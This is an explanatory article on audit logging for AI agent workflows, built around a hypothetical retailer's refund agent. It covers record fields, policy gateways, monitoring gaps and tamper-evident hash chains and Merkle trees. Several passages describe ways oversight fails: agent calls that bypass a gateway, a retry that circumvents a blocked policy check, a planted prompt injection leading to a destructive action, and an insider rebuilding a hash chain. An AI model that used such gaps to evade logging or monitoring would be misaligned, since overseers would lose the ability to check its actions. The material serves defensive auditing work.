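# Audit logs for automated AI workflows and their blind spots

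## What an audit log of an automated AI workflow is

An audit log is a series of records that an organisation keeps so that someone can later check what a computer system did. The security glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a chronological record of system activities, including who accessed the system and what operations it performed. Banks and hospitals have kept such logs for decades. The logs matter more now that organisations let AI systems do long chains of work with nobody watching each step. When a company wants to know why its software paid a customer, deleted a file or sent an email, the log may be most of the evidence it has.

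Keeping records for audit is older than computers. Financial auditors trace a figure in the accounts back to its invoice and signature. Computer security adopted the method to find out who had entered a system and what they did there, and aviation contributed the flight recorder, which is built to survive a crash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) takes its title from aviation and its technique from security logging. The paper describes its cryptography as standard. It says the change is that AI systems now take the kind of consequential, disputable actions that only human operators and cloud services took before.

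### The parts of a workflow

A large language model by itself only turns text into text, so engineers wrap it in other code that lets it act. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines this code, the harness, as the execution system that surrounds a model and determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state, when checks run and when the work stops. A model inside a harness becomes an agent, which chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool call is one request by the agent to an outside function, such as a database query or a payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count software as an agent unless the model controls the sequence of steps, which excludes simple chatbots and classifiers that sort reviews by mood.

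An orchestration system runs the whole workflow, selecting which model, tool or person acts next and passing data between them. When a single agent does the entire job, the harness and the orchestration system may be the same program.

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's refund workflow receives 10,000 requests a day. A manager set a threshold of $100. A model settles the 9,000 requests below that amount on its own, and the other 1,000 go to five human approvers, about 200 a day each.

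This design is ordinary. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, and says large refunds should trigger human oversight until the organisation is confident in the agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends a stricter baseline: reading data needs no approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and financial transactions need stricter approval. A $40 refund is a financial transaction, so the retailer falls short of that baseline 9,000 times a day unless its threshold counts as what AWS calls a persistent trust grant. Under such a grant, a reviewer approves a pattern once and later matching cases go through. AWS accepts these grants for routine operations but warns that they change when a person exercises judgement.

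### One run from trigger to payment

A customer fills in a form to request a refund because her $64 kettle arrived cracked. The form is the trigger. The orchestration system opens a run, meaning one pass through the workflow, and gives it an identifier. The harness then builds a prompt from the retailer's instructions, the refund policy, a description of each tool and the customer's message, and sends it to the model.

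The rest is a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent. The model replies with either a request for a tool call or a final message for the user, which ends the loop. If it requests a tool call, the harness makes the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. For the kettle, the model might request the order record, then the customer's photograph, then a payment of $64. Bolin mentions agents making hundreds of tool calls in one turn. In Codex, each request is a structured item with the tool's name, its arguments and a call identifier. The result is a separate item with the same identifier, so anyone reading the record can pair them.

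Unlike the look-ups, the payment has a side effect, meaning it changes something outside the workflow, in this case the customer's bank balance. The model only outputs text requesting the payment, and the harness passes that request to the payment service.

Because of this division of labour, the harness keeps the log, not the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of the company's hosted agent service, describes a harness that writes events during the loop to a "session", an append-only log (one that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones). Anthropic's engineers at first put the session, the harness and the agent's workspace in one software container, so when a container failed, they lost the session too. They then moved the log outside the container. If a harness crashes now, a replacement reads the log and resumes from the last event. According to Anthropic's *The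 evolution of agentic surfaces*, the session holds every model call, tool call and result, which is enough to reconstruct a whole run.

Even a log that full differs from the text the model was given. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on long runs the harness summarises or trims older material. Bolin describes Codex doing this automatically past a set length. The log might therefore contain the retailer's refund policy word for word, even though the model had only a summary of it when it requested the payment. To check for this, an investigator needs the prompt the harness sent at that step.

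Suppose a larger refund, $240 for a coffee machine, needs a person's approval. *Guardrails and human review*, part of OpenAI's developer documentation, explains how a developer can mark a tool as needing approval. When the model tries to call that tool, the run records an "approval interruption" and does not execute the call. The application stores the run's state, and once a person approves or rejects the call, the same run resumes from that state, perhaps hours later. A decent log of the refund therefore has separate entries for the model's request, the pause, the approver's decision and the payment.

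Other systems, such as the payment service and the order database, also keep their own logs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual corporate arrangement, in which one agent action can trigger separate decisions at the network firewall, the identity provider, the device check and the data gate. Each writes its own record without access to the agent's full plan. Someone has to combine these records, and where several agents work together, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that job to whoever operates the orchestration layer.

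### Log, trail, trace and live monitoring

Four terms overlap in everyday use. The main differences lie in who reads the material and what for.

| Term | What it is | Main reader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log | The stored sequence of event records | Auditor, regulator, incident investigator | To check afterwards what happened and on whose authority |
| Audit trail | The path through those records from an outcome back to the actions and people behind it | The same people, with one case in hand | To account for a particular refund |
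| Trace | The linked records of one run | Developer | To find and fix a fault |
| Live monitoring | A continuous watch on current events, with alerts | Operator on duty | To step in while the run can still be stopped |

The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, treats "audit log" and "audit trail" as synonyms and expects the record to permit reconstruction of a transaction "from inception to final results". ATIS's *audit trail* entry, in a telecommunications glossary, includes a narrower sense of a logical path that links events and lets someone trace the transactions behind a record. The narrower sense is useful because a log can contain many entries without linking them. For example, if the payment service's record of the $64 lacks the run's identifier, nobody can reliably match it to the workflow's record of that run, even though both records exist.

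Traces do have such links. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, documentation from an open-source project for collecting data about running software, describes a trace as a set of "spans", each covering one unit of work with a start and end time. All the spans in a trace share an identifier, and each one except the root also carries its parent's identifier. The kettle run would have a root span for the whole request, with a span beneath it for each model call and tool call. A developer looking at that tree can see that the photograph took forty seconds to load. Tracing is meant for problems like this. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* presents its purpose as troubleshooting, including problems nobody foresaw.

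Sources disagree on whether the retailer could keep its traces and use them as its audit log. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how agents are built, gives some support to the idea, since it lists debugging, compliance auditing and post-incident analysis as uses of the same step-by-step records. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* rejects it on the grounds that a debugging log contains whatever each piece of code happens to emit, with no guarantee that it is complete or unaltered, while an audit record has to follow a fixed schema and make sense to an outsider who may read it years later with only part of the evidence. I think the disagreement is about guarantees. One payment event can feed both the developer's trace and the auditor's log, but a trace normally comes with no assurance that it includes every payment.

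The contents also differ by reader. Shi and DiFranzo point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which user request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted it. Auditors need the policy versions and permissions that a developer can often do without. People outside the organisation need less information, in a plainer form. Shi and DiFranzo list four items for someone affected by an action they never ordered: the action, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a route to correction.

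Live monitoring can use the same entries as the audit log, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that organisations deploying agents run alerts on their audit data. Monitoring differs from a later review of the log in its timing. An alert that refunds have doubled within an hour lets an operator halt the workflow, whereas an investigator reading the log a month later can only use it to work out which refunds were wrong.

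### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with the example of a company agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company has to find out what happened, whether the system followed policy, and who or what was responsible.

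Nian and colleagues define accountability as being able to settle those matters, and they treat it as the goal. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing the behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A retailer can therefore have an auditable refund workflow that nobody has audited, or hire auditors who can't reach a verdict because the system doesn't give them enough trustworthy evidence.

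A defensible verdict, by their definition, includes the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated policy, the component or chain of components responsible, and how the record was protected against alteration. Any of these can be missing even when the others are sound. Suppose the log shows that the agent queried customer records and then sent the email, but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent retried with modified content, and that a person approved the second attempt. Both logged actions are accurate, but the auditor cannot distinguish a run with no blocked attempts from a retry that circumvented the policy.

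Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Their argument seems right but is mostly conceptual. Their experiments test separate pieces with tools they built themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not fully audited a single deployed system.

Nian and colleagues also have a rather thin notion of accountability, since an auditor can achieve it alone with the log. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, ask for identifiable actors, some means of questioning them and holding them responsible, and the possibility of consequences. Shi and DiFranzo likewise treat a log as possible evidence in an accountability procedure, not as the procedure itself. Suppose an auditor establishes that an approver at the retailer passed the $240 refund against policy. Nian and colleagues could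 stop there. On the fuller view, which better fits ordinary use of the word, someone must also be able to question the approver, or the manager who set up the process, and the answers must be able to have consequences.

### Four questions to put to any log

An investigator can ask whether the log is unaltered, whether it is complete, whether it gives the true reason for each decision, and whether anyone uses it well. The investigator can infer little about the other three from a good answer to one.

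*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a system that protects the events it receives from tampering but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that it receives every event. In tests on synthetic workloads, the full system that Bindschaedler and colleagues built detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder records, or to show different histories to different readers, and it raised no false alarms. The designers also exclude the model's raw reasoning, which leaves open why the model acted as it did. They exclude it because it varies between providers and versions, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be something a provider's contract forbids customers to log.

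At the retailer, an employee with database access could, after a complaint, change the approver's name in an otherwise complete log. The payment service could time out and pay the $64 twice, while the harness records only one payment in a log that nobody alters. The log could record every event and include the model's explanation that the photograph showed a crack, when the customer's threat of a bad review had actually changed the outcome. Or the log could have none of these problems but go unread.

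There is less evidence about how logs are used than about how they are built. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and found that 37 clearly described monitoring or traces. Only four clearly described a checker independent of the agent, two described a way to undo or repair an action, and one described a way for a person to challenge an action. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and one person did the main coding of the documents. The figures cover only what has been made public, so the systems may have controls that companies have not published.

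## What the orchestration system records about a decision

To check whether the $240 refund for the coffee machine was proper, an auditor has to reconstruct the decision from several records. How well that works depends largely on which fields the developers included.

### How a record is made

Every record carries its own ID and the ID of the run it belongs to. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format with eleven required fields. Five identify the record, the run (which Sharif calls a session), the agent, the agent's software version, and the preceding record. The other six hold the time, the type of action, its details, its outcome, a grade for how thoroughly the agent's identity has been verified, and a hash of the preceding record. The hash is a digital fingerprint that helps expose later changes to that record.

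Developers usually label a record's pointer to an earlier record "parent", but the word has two meanings. In Sharif's format, the parent is the record that came before, so the pointers give only the order of events. In a trace, the parent is the larger piece of work that contains this one. The difference matters when an agent does two things at once. If it fetches the order and the photograph of the coffee machine together, a trace can put both under one parent, while a strictly ordered log has to list one before the other. Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder has an optional tag for simultaneous events, so that readers don't mistake the order in which the recorder wrote them for cause and effect.

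Timestamps can show events in the wrong order. Sharif requires that times within a run never go backwards, but the agent may control its own clock, so Sharif also suggests comparing the agent's timestamps with those from the tool servers. The retailer's approval screen and its payment service probably run on different machines. If their clocks differ by two minutes, a payment made one minute after its approval can appear to come before it.

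The system can also record versions, since a refund paid in March and another paid in June may have come from different models, working from different instructions under different policies. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a list of agreed field names for AI traces, has one field for the model the developer requested and another for the model that replied. In its examples, the request is for "gpt-4" and the reply comes from "gpt-4-0613", a dated version. For prompts, Ojewale and colleagues log each change of template or settings as a separate event. A refund record then needs only the deployment's identifier, which the auditor can use to look up the template that was live at the time. This saves storage, but it fails if someone edits the template without triggering an event.

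### Inside the agent, at a gateway or in the receiving system

A recorder inside the agent's own software can capture the most material: the prompt, the model's reply, failed attempts and retries. However, a bug in that software can also break the recording. A recorder at the gateway, a checkpoint that outgoing tool calls pass through, gets each call's name and arguments but little information about what the model read beforehand. The gateway can also stop the call. The receiving system, here the payment service, has the best evidence that money moved, including by some other route, but it has no copy of the photograph or the refund policy.

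Two of these records are more useful together than either is alone, because an auditor can compare them. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for a gateway, describes a planned test of this kind. The test would count the calls that reach the receiving system while parts of the gateway crash and restart, then check that every call has a log record.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a working gateway that connects to an agent through a small code library added to the agent's program. When the model's reply contains a tool request, the library sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway and suspends the agent. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks. It then applies the organisation's policies and returns allow, block or pending. For a pending call, a reviewer looks at the tool, the full arguments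 and the warnings, and clicks Allow or Block. The agent waits up to five minutes, which is too short for a reviewer who checks requests only occasionally. The gateway signs and stores a record of each decision.

Aegis has a gateway, but it relies on a library inside the agent to send calls there. Yuan and colleagues say that Aegis offers no defence against a call made outside that library.

In a test of 1,000 consecutive tool calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay exceeded 23.1 milliseconds for one call in a hundred. Users would hardly notice this, since a model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to reply. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a set assembled from published techniques and earlier benchmarks. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which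 resembles a common attack.

The perfect score on attacks shows only that the patterns catch known tricks, since the same team picked the attacks and wrote the patterns. The 1.2% false alarm rate is harder to apply to another company. If each of the retailer's 10,000 daily refunds takes three tool calls, that rate would mean 360 false alarms a day. But all the errors came from one style of query, so the retailer's rate would depend on how its developers write queries, and could be close to zero or much higher. The retailer would also need its own policy to catch a $240 payment to the wrong customer, because such a payment contains no attack pattern.

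The delay seems to be low across designs. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds per event for their full system. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports about 174 microseconds for all the checks on a request with one tool call, averaged over 5,000 runs on a laptop, and *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports about 2.7 milliseconds per execution. These systems do different amounts of work, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that speed is a weak reason to leave out audit records.

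### Eight fields for one refund

Bindschaedler and colleagues put eight fields into each event of the Flight Recorder. For the coffee machine they might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | The $240 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed | Pay $240 to the customer's card |
| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version | The $100 rule, verdict "escalate", refund policy version 7 |
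| Human approval | The approver, the text the approver saw, and the time | Approver 3, the request as it appeared on screen, 14:05 |
| Execution | The exact command that went to the tool | The payment request as sent |
| Effects | The result, change or error that came back | "Paid", with a payment reference |
| Context provenance | Sources the agent used, with fingerprints of their content, earlier tool results, and whether the system was live or a test | The policy page, the order record and the photograph, on the live system |
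| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent program, its tool code and its add-ons | This week's harness and payment code |
| Delegation provenance | The agent that asked for the action, its own log entry and the limits of its authority | Empty, unless another agent passed the case on |

Recording intent separately from execution helps auditors locate faults. Suppose the customer receives $2,400. If the model proposed $240 and the command contained $2,400, the error lies in the code between them. If the model proposed $2,400, the auditor should look at what the model had read. The effects field is useful for a similar reason, because it holds the payment service's reply itself, whereas the agent's closing message is only the agent's account of that reply.

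The approval field requires unusual detail, including the prompt shown to the approver. An approver who saw only "Refund $240?" had much less to go on than one who could see the photograph. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend that real deployments use a cryptographic signature to tie the approver's identity to the specific action, since anyone with access to the software can type a name into a text field.

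The description of the scheme's eight fields omits the model version and the prompt template, and the retailer should add both. A fingerprint of the agent program would reveal a new template only if the template is part of the program, and it would not reveal that a provider had replaced the model without changing its name.

### Who allowed the workflow to run this way

All eight fields describe a single action. They leave out who set the threshold at $100, who let the agent make payments, and whether anyone has suspended the usual rule. Ojewale and colleagues treat these choices as events to log alongside the technical ones.

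The paper defines three types of decision event. An approval authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or scope. An attestation formally states something, for instance that testing is complete or that a licence covers the data. Each event records who made the decision, why, and which models, datasets or deployments it applies to. It also records any limits, such as permitted countries or user groups, and includes references to supporting documents.

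The waiver is the type most likely to change an auditor's verdict. Say the retailer's manager raises the threshold to $250 for two weeks in December to clear a backlog. The coffee machine refund then goes through without an approver. An auditor who has only the refund's records and the ordinary policy would count it, and every other refund between $100 and $250 in those two weeks, as a violation. With the waiver in the log, the auditor can see who allowed the exception and when it ended, so a $240 refund that skipped approval on day fifteen would still count as a violation.

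Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that this is practical. A manager or compliance officer runs a command that prompts for the owner, reason and scope, and the library writes the answers to the same log as the technical events. They illustrate its use with hypothetical cases at a bank and a hospital.

Nian and colleagues object that this scheme records the life of a model rather than the run of an agent. It has an event for the start of fine-tuning (further training on a company's own data) but none for a retry or a hand-over to another agent. The objection is fair, though it mostly shows that the retailer needs both kinds of record. The two must share an identifier, because the auditor can't tell whether the waiver covered the refund unless the refund's record includes the identifier of the deployment named in the waiver.

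### Two formats that others could share

If every company defines its own log fields, an outside auditor has to learn each company's format from scratch. Two attempts at a common format have taken quite different approaches.

Sharif's paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, the organisation that develops internet standards. No IETF group has endorsed it, and the version dated 29 March 2026 has an expiry date of 29 September. It is also rough in places. For example, the run identifiers in its worked example do not follow the format it prescribes.

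The draft has seven types of action: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error and lifecycle (starting, stopping, changing configuration). Human approval is not among them. An escalation record holds the reason the agent turned to a person and the person's identifier, but not the person's answer. An optional field covers cases where a person "intervened in or overrode" the agent's action, and a developer could stretch it to fit a routine approval. In Sharif's worked example, a payment agent handles a £500 transfer and logs a decision of type "approve" with a confidence of 0.97, fifteen milliseconds after the result of a sanctions check. The agent made that decision itself, but an auditor who searched the coffee machine's run for "approve" might mistake a similar record for the manager's consent.

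Sharif also bans raw inputs and outputs from the log to protect privacy, so the log holds only a hash of each tool's parameters. The hash can confirm that a document the retailer produces later is the original, but the auditor can't read an amount such as "$240" from it. To check any rule about amounts, the auditor needs the raw data, which the retailer may keep in a separate system.

OpenTelemetry's conventions, which come from software monitoring, require only two fields in every record of an agent's work: the name of the operation and the AI provider. They also require the agent's identifier and version, the conversation's identifier and the requested model when these are available or applicable. Prompts and messages are left out unless the developer opts in. The April 2026 version names eight operations, such as calling a model or executing a tool. Like the IETF draft, it has none for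 a person's approval, though developers may add their own operations.

A bigger difficulty for an audit log is that these names keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists revisions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the AI provider, and version 1.41 added an operation for invoking a workflow. OpenTelemetry asks existing tools not to switch to the new names by default, so that users' systems keep working. One company's traces can therefore contain both the old and the new name, and a search for one will miss the other. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August they were still marked "Development" with no official release there. A retailer that expects to read its logs in five years should store the version of the conventions with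 each record.

The draft requires records to be kept in order and protected against changes, but their content is hidden. OpenTelemetry can record the content, though most of it is optional. The retailer could build on either but would have to define its own approval record.

### When the log has enough fields to decide

Nian and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a set of fields is sufficient. They divide auditability into five dimensions, one for each part of a defensible verdict, and give each dimension two measures.

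| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all; average share of the necessary fields that survive for each of them |
| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that the log covers; number of steps, or amount of time, in the phases it misses |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules that are decidable from the record; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
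| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them; average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Level of protection, from none to digital signatures; time needed to verify it |

The measures come in pairs because one number can be misleading. A log that contains every payment but no amounts scores perfectly on the share of actions but badly on the share of fields. A log that covers nine out of ten phases may have missed one step or a thousand. An organisation sets a minimum for most of these measures, and a run counts as auditable if it meets every minimum. Nian and colleagues admit they have no evidence on where to set the minimums.

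They also rate Aegis, which two of them helped to build. They say it directly supports four dimensions but only partially supports responsibility attribution, because it records which program made a call and in which session, but not the full chain of people and agents who asked for it.

The most useful part of the framework by Nian and colleagues is its three possible results for checking a rule against a log: the run complied, the run violated the rule, or the rule is undecidable from the record. An auditor can find compliance or a violation only if every field the rule needs survives in the log's record of the steps that bear on the rule. If even one field is missing, the rule is undecidable, however many events the log contains.

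The retailer requires prior approval for refunds over $100, so F contains the amount, the approval, the time of the payment and the time of the approval. If the approval screen saves the word "approved" and the approver's name but no time, the log for the coffee machine shows a refund of $240, an approval by approver 3 and a payment at 14:07. The approver may have clicked at 14:05, or the payment may have gone out first and the approver may have clicked the next morning after a colleague noticed. The log is the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell whether approval came before payment. The same problem affects every large refund with a recorded approval, as many as 1,000 a day, and another year of records in the same format would not help.

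One missing field also tends to affect several rules together. Imagine that the retailer has five:

- No refund exceeds the price paid.
- No order gets two refunds.
- No approver handles their own order.
- Refunds over $100 need prior approval.
- An approval lapses after 48 hours.

If the log records everything except the approval time, an auditor can decide the first three of the five rules, so the share of decidable rules is 0.6. Adding that timestamp raises the share to 1.

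Nian and colleagues call the proposition "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the meaning of "needs". It is also a little too strict when applied to individual refunds. The $64 kettle falls below the threshold, so the amount alone shows that the rule did not apply, and the missing time is irrelevant. A $180 refund with no approval record is a violation if the log is complete, and the auditor doesn't need a time to establish that either. If the log may have lost records, the auditor can't tell a missing approval from a missing entry. Nian and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in their measure of phases, which does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

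Other evidence can also substitute for a missing field. If the harness writes the approval as a separate record in an append-only log, an approval record before the payment record shows that the approval came first, even without a timestamp. This works only if the harness writes the approval when it happens, rather than copying it in later from another system. The retailer might also find the approval time in the approval software's own database. If no system stored the time, later analysis can't recover it.

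All of this applies to what Nian and colleagues call structural policies, rules that a machine can check from fields. "Refund only genuine damage" is not such a rule. The log can record that the agent opened a photograph, but someone still has to look at the photograph to judge whether the damage is genuine.

### Searching the log

Separate fields also make records easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by planting failures in simulated logs and then asking questions an investigator might ask. In one scenario, an agent reads a document that contains hidden instructions and later takes a destructive action. The researchers compared a text search of a plain log with a lookup of specific fields in the Flight Recorder's format.

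The comparison measured precision, the share of returned records that answer the question. To find the policy check on the destructive action, the text search looked for words such as "guardrail" and returned 79 records, of which one was correct, for a precision of 0.013. To find out whether another agent had delegated the action, it returned all 13 records that mentioned delegation, of which one was correct, for a precision of 0.077. The field look-ups had a precision of 1.0 on both questions and missed no correct records.

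The retailer would want this because searching the log for "approval" would return almost all of it. The word probably occurs in the refund policy, which is part of the prompt in every one of the retailer's 10,000 daily runs.

The gap may be smaller in practice, because a competent investigator with a plain log would do more than search for one word. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline is not a mature audit system and that part of the gain comes from the query tool. They wrote both the failures and the questions, so they could look up the relevant rule by its exact name, but someone investigating a real complaint often does not know which rule to look for. They also ran this test only once, on a fixed set of events.

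Another weakness of simulated logs is that the simulator fills in the fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues also used 38 real events from five runs of a coding agent, but only to check the recording delay. Those events had fewer fields filled in than the simulated ones, and none was an approval or a delegation, so the test can't show how often real systems leave the approver blank. If the retailer's software leaves it blank in a third of cases, a search for refunds approved by approver 3 could have a precision of 1.0 and still miss a third of them, with no sign that any are missing.

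*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) offers a rare comparison between a test set-up and a real product. In the test set-up, which kept its data in memory, writing an audit record took a median of 39 to 56 microseconds, depending on the model. In the product, which wrote to a database, it took 6.34 milliseconds, over a hundred times as long but still short compared with a model's reply. More seriously, every tool call in the test set-up went through a permission check, while the product's tool calls that belonged to a fixed procedure never reached the approval check. The developers had connected that check only to a different mode of working, which a simulation of the intended design would not have revealed.

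### From a claim back to its evidence

Auditors often start with the last message of a run, in which the agent might report that a photograph shows a cracked water tank and that it has therefore refunded $240. They then look for the records that support this message, but in a long run those records may be hundreds of entries apart.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links claims to the records behind them. The tool runs alongside an agent (OpenAI's Codex in the tests) and copies the session as it happens, using software hooks that fire at set moments, such as before and after a tool call. Because the hooks may miss some tool calls, it also keeps a copy of the full transcript. It organizes this material into three layers. The bottom layer holds the original records. The middle layer groups them into pieces of evidence, such as a file or a command together with its output.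 The top layer groups the evidence into phases of work, such as planning, inspecting and validating.

Labelled links connect the pieces. A command "uses" one file and "produces" another, a change is "checked by" a test, and a result "supports" a claim. In the refund example, an auditor could click on the agent's last message, follow a "supports" link to the photograph, and open the record of the call that fetched it.

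Kim and colleagues tried LEDGER on two tasks. In one, an agent added a route-finding function to an existing code library, and its closing message reported a single passing test run. The links showed that after the first version passed its tests, the agent checked how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and wrote a new test for it. A reviewer could therefore see which test covered which behaviour. In the other task, the agent analysed air-quality data, and the reviewer could trace the reported daily pattern back through a chart and a table to a script that the agent had repaired after it failed once.

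These are demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues did not measure whether reviewers find more errors with the tool or find them faster. Ordinary code produces the bottom layer, but an AI model decides which records belong together and draws the links. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records open to the reviewer. A "supports" link from the photograph to the refund means that a second model judged the photograph relevant, while the underlying records show only that the agent fetched the photograph before it paid.

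## What protection against tampering proves

An auditor who traces a refund back through its records also needs to know whether anyone has edited them since. Tamper evidence lets a reader detect such a change but doesn't prevent it. In their 1998 paper *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey point out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting log entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium that can't be rewritten, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not erase its log.

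### From append-only storage to a hash chain

Append-only storage protects old records only as long as nobody can bypass the software that prevents changes to them. A database administrator at the retailer might turn off that protection, edit a record and turn the protection back on, and the records would show no sign of the edit.

A hash chain adds a sign of tampering because each record stores the fingerprint of the record before it. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint for a record of any size. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

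Here is a three-record chain for an $80 refund on a lamp, with invented four-character fingerprints in place of real ones. The verifier recomputes the last column at each check.

| Record | Content | Stored fingerprint of the previous record | Fingerprint of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run opened | None | 5c1e |
| 2 | Refund of $80 paid | 5c1e | a93f |
| 3 | Run closed | a93f | 07d2 |

Suppose an employee has taken $720 from the refund account and changes the $80 in record 2 to $800 to hide the gap. The fingerprint of record 1 is still 5c1e, which matches the copy in record 2. The fingerprint of record 2 is now 61b8, but record 3 still contains the old one, a93f, so the second comparison fails. Under Sharif's procedure, the verifier reports a break at record 3, one record after the edit. An auditor who suspects that the old amount was $80 can put that figure back and check whether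 the fingerprint is a93f again.

The employee could then replace a93f with 61b8 in record 3. Since record 3 is the last one, no later record contradicts it and every comparison passes. In a longer log, the employee would also have to rebuild all the later records, but at the Flight Recorder's speed of about 48 microseconds per event, rebuilding 10,000 records would take about half a second. Sharif accepts that a false record can go undetected if the attacker can also modify everything after it.

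The chain alone therefore reveals only accidental damage and careless edits. Detecting careful edits requires a recent fingerprint stored where the editor can't reach it. Sharif proposes computing one fingerprint for the whole run when it closes and storing it in a separate append-only system.

Chains can also raise false alarms. If one program saves the amount as "80" and another later saves it as "80.0", the fingerprints differ even though nobody has tampered with anything. To avoid this, Sharif requires a standard form of JSON, a common text format for data. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format instead because they consider JSON too ambiguous about details such as decimals.

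### Signatures and keys that disappear

With a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a value from the record, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. The employee would now need the private key to pass off the $800 record as genuine. But if the key is on the machine that holds the log, anyone who takes over the machine also gets the key. In a revised draft of August 2026, Sharif describes five trust levels and, for the top three, recommends that a gateway or another component separate from the agent write the records and sign them with its own key.

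Schneier and Kelsey found a way for a machine to hold a key without endangering its old records. The machine uses the key to compute an authentication code for each new entry, then hashes the key to produce the next one and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and, because hashing can't be reversed, can't use it to forge entry 499. A second, trusted machine has the first key and can derive the others to check the log. The intruder can still delete old entries but can't write convincing replacements, so the trusted machine will detect the gap the next time the machines communicate.

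### Proving that one record belongs to the log

The retailer could prove that the lamp refund is in the log by handing over the whole chain, but a Merkle tree allows a much shorter proof. *Verifiable data structures*, from transparency.dev, explains the tree with four records. The software hashes each record, hashes the four results in pairs, and then hashes the two new results together into a single fingerprint at the top, called the root. Changing any record changes every fingerprint above it, including the root.

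To check record 1, a verifier needs the record itself, the fingerprint of record 2, and the combined fingerprint of records 3 and 4. The verifier can use these to recompute the root and compare it with a trusted copy. The proof contains two fingerprints, one for each level of pairing.

The Flight Recorder puts 100 events into each tree in its main tests. A tree that size needs seven levels of pairing, since six can cover only 64 records and seven can cover 128. The proof for one event contains one 32-byte fingerprint per level, or 224 bytes in total, compared with 3,200 bytes for a list of all 100 fingerprints. The saving grows with the log, since doubling the number of records adds only one fingerprint to the proof. Crosby and Wallach report in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that, for a log of 80 million events, a plain chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that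 one event is present, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes.

### Anchoring the log outside the company

Neither a chain nor a tree prevents the retailer from keeping two conflicting logs, which security researchers call a fork. In one, a manager approved the $240 coffee machine refund, and in the other nobody did. Each log is consistent, so every check passes for both a regulator who sees the first and a supplier who sees the second.

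An outside anchor exposes the fork by fixing one version in a place that the retailer does not control. At the end of each batch, the Flight Recorder hashes the new tree's root together with the value for the previous batch:

R(t) = H(M(t) ‖ R(t−1))

M(t) is the root of batch t, R(t−1) is the previous batch's value, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function applied to the result. The recorder publishes R(t) on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. If somebody removes an entire batch, the next published value no longer matches the one calculated from the remaining log. The refund's details stay off the blockchain.

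A timestamping authority or a transparency log can serve as the anchor instead of a blockchain. The authority can sign a fingerprint together with the time, and the transparency log, which is an append-only public register, can issue a receipt for the fingerprint. In June 2026 the IETF published a standard for transparency log services, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026).

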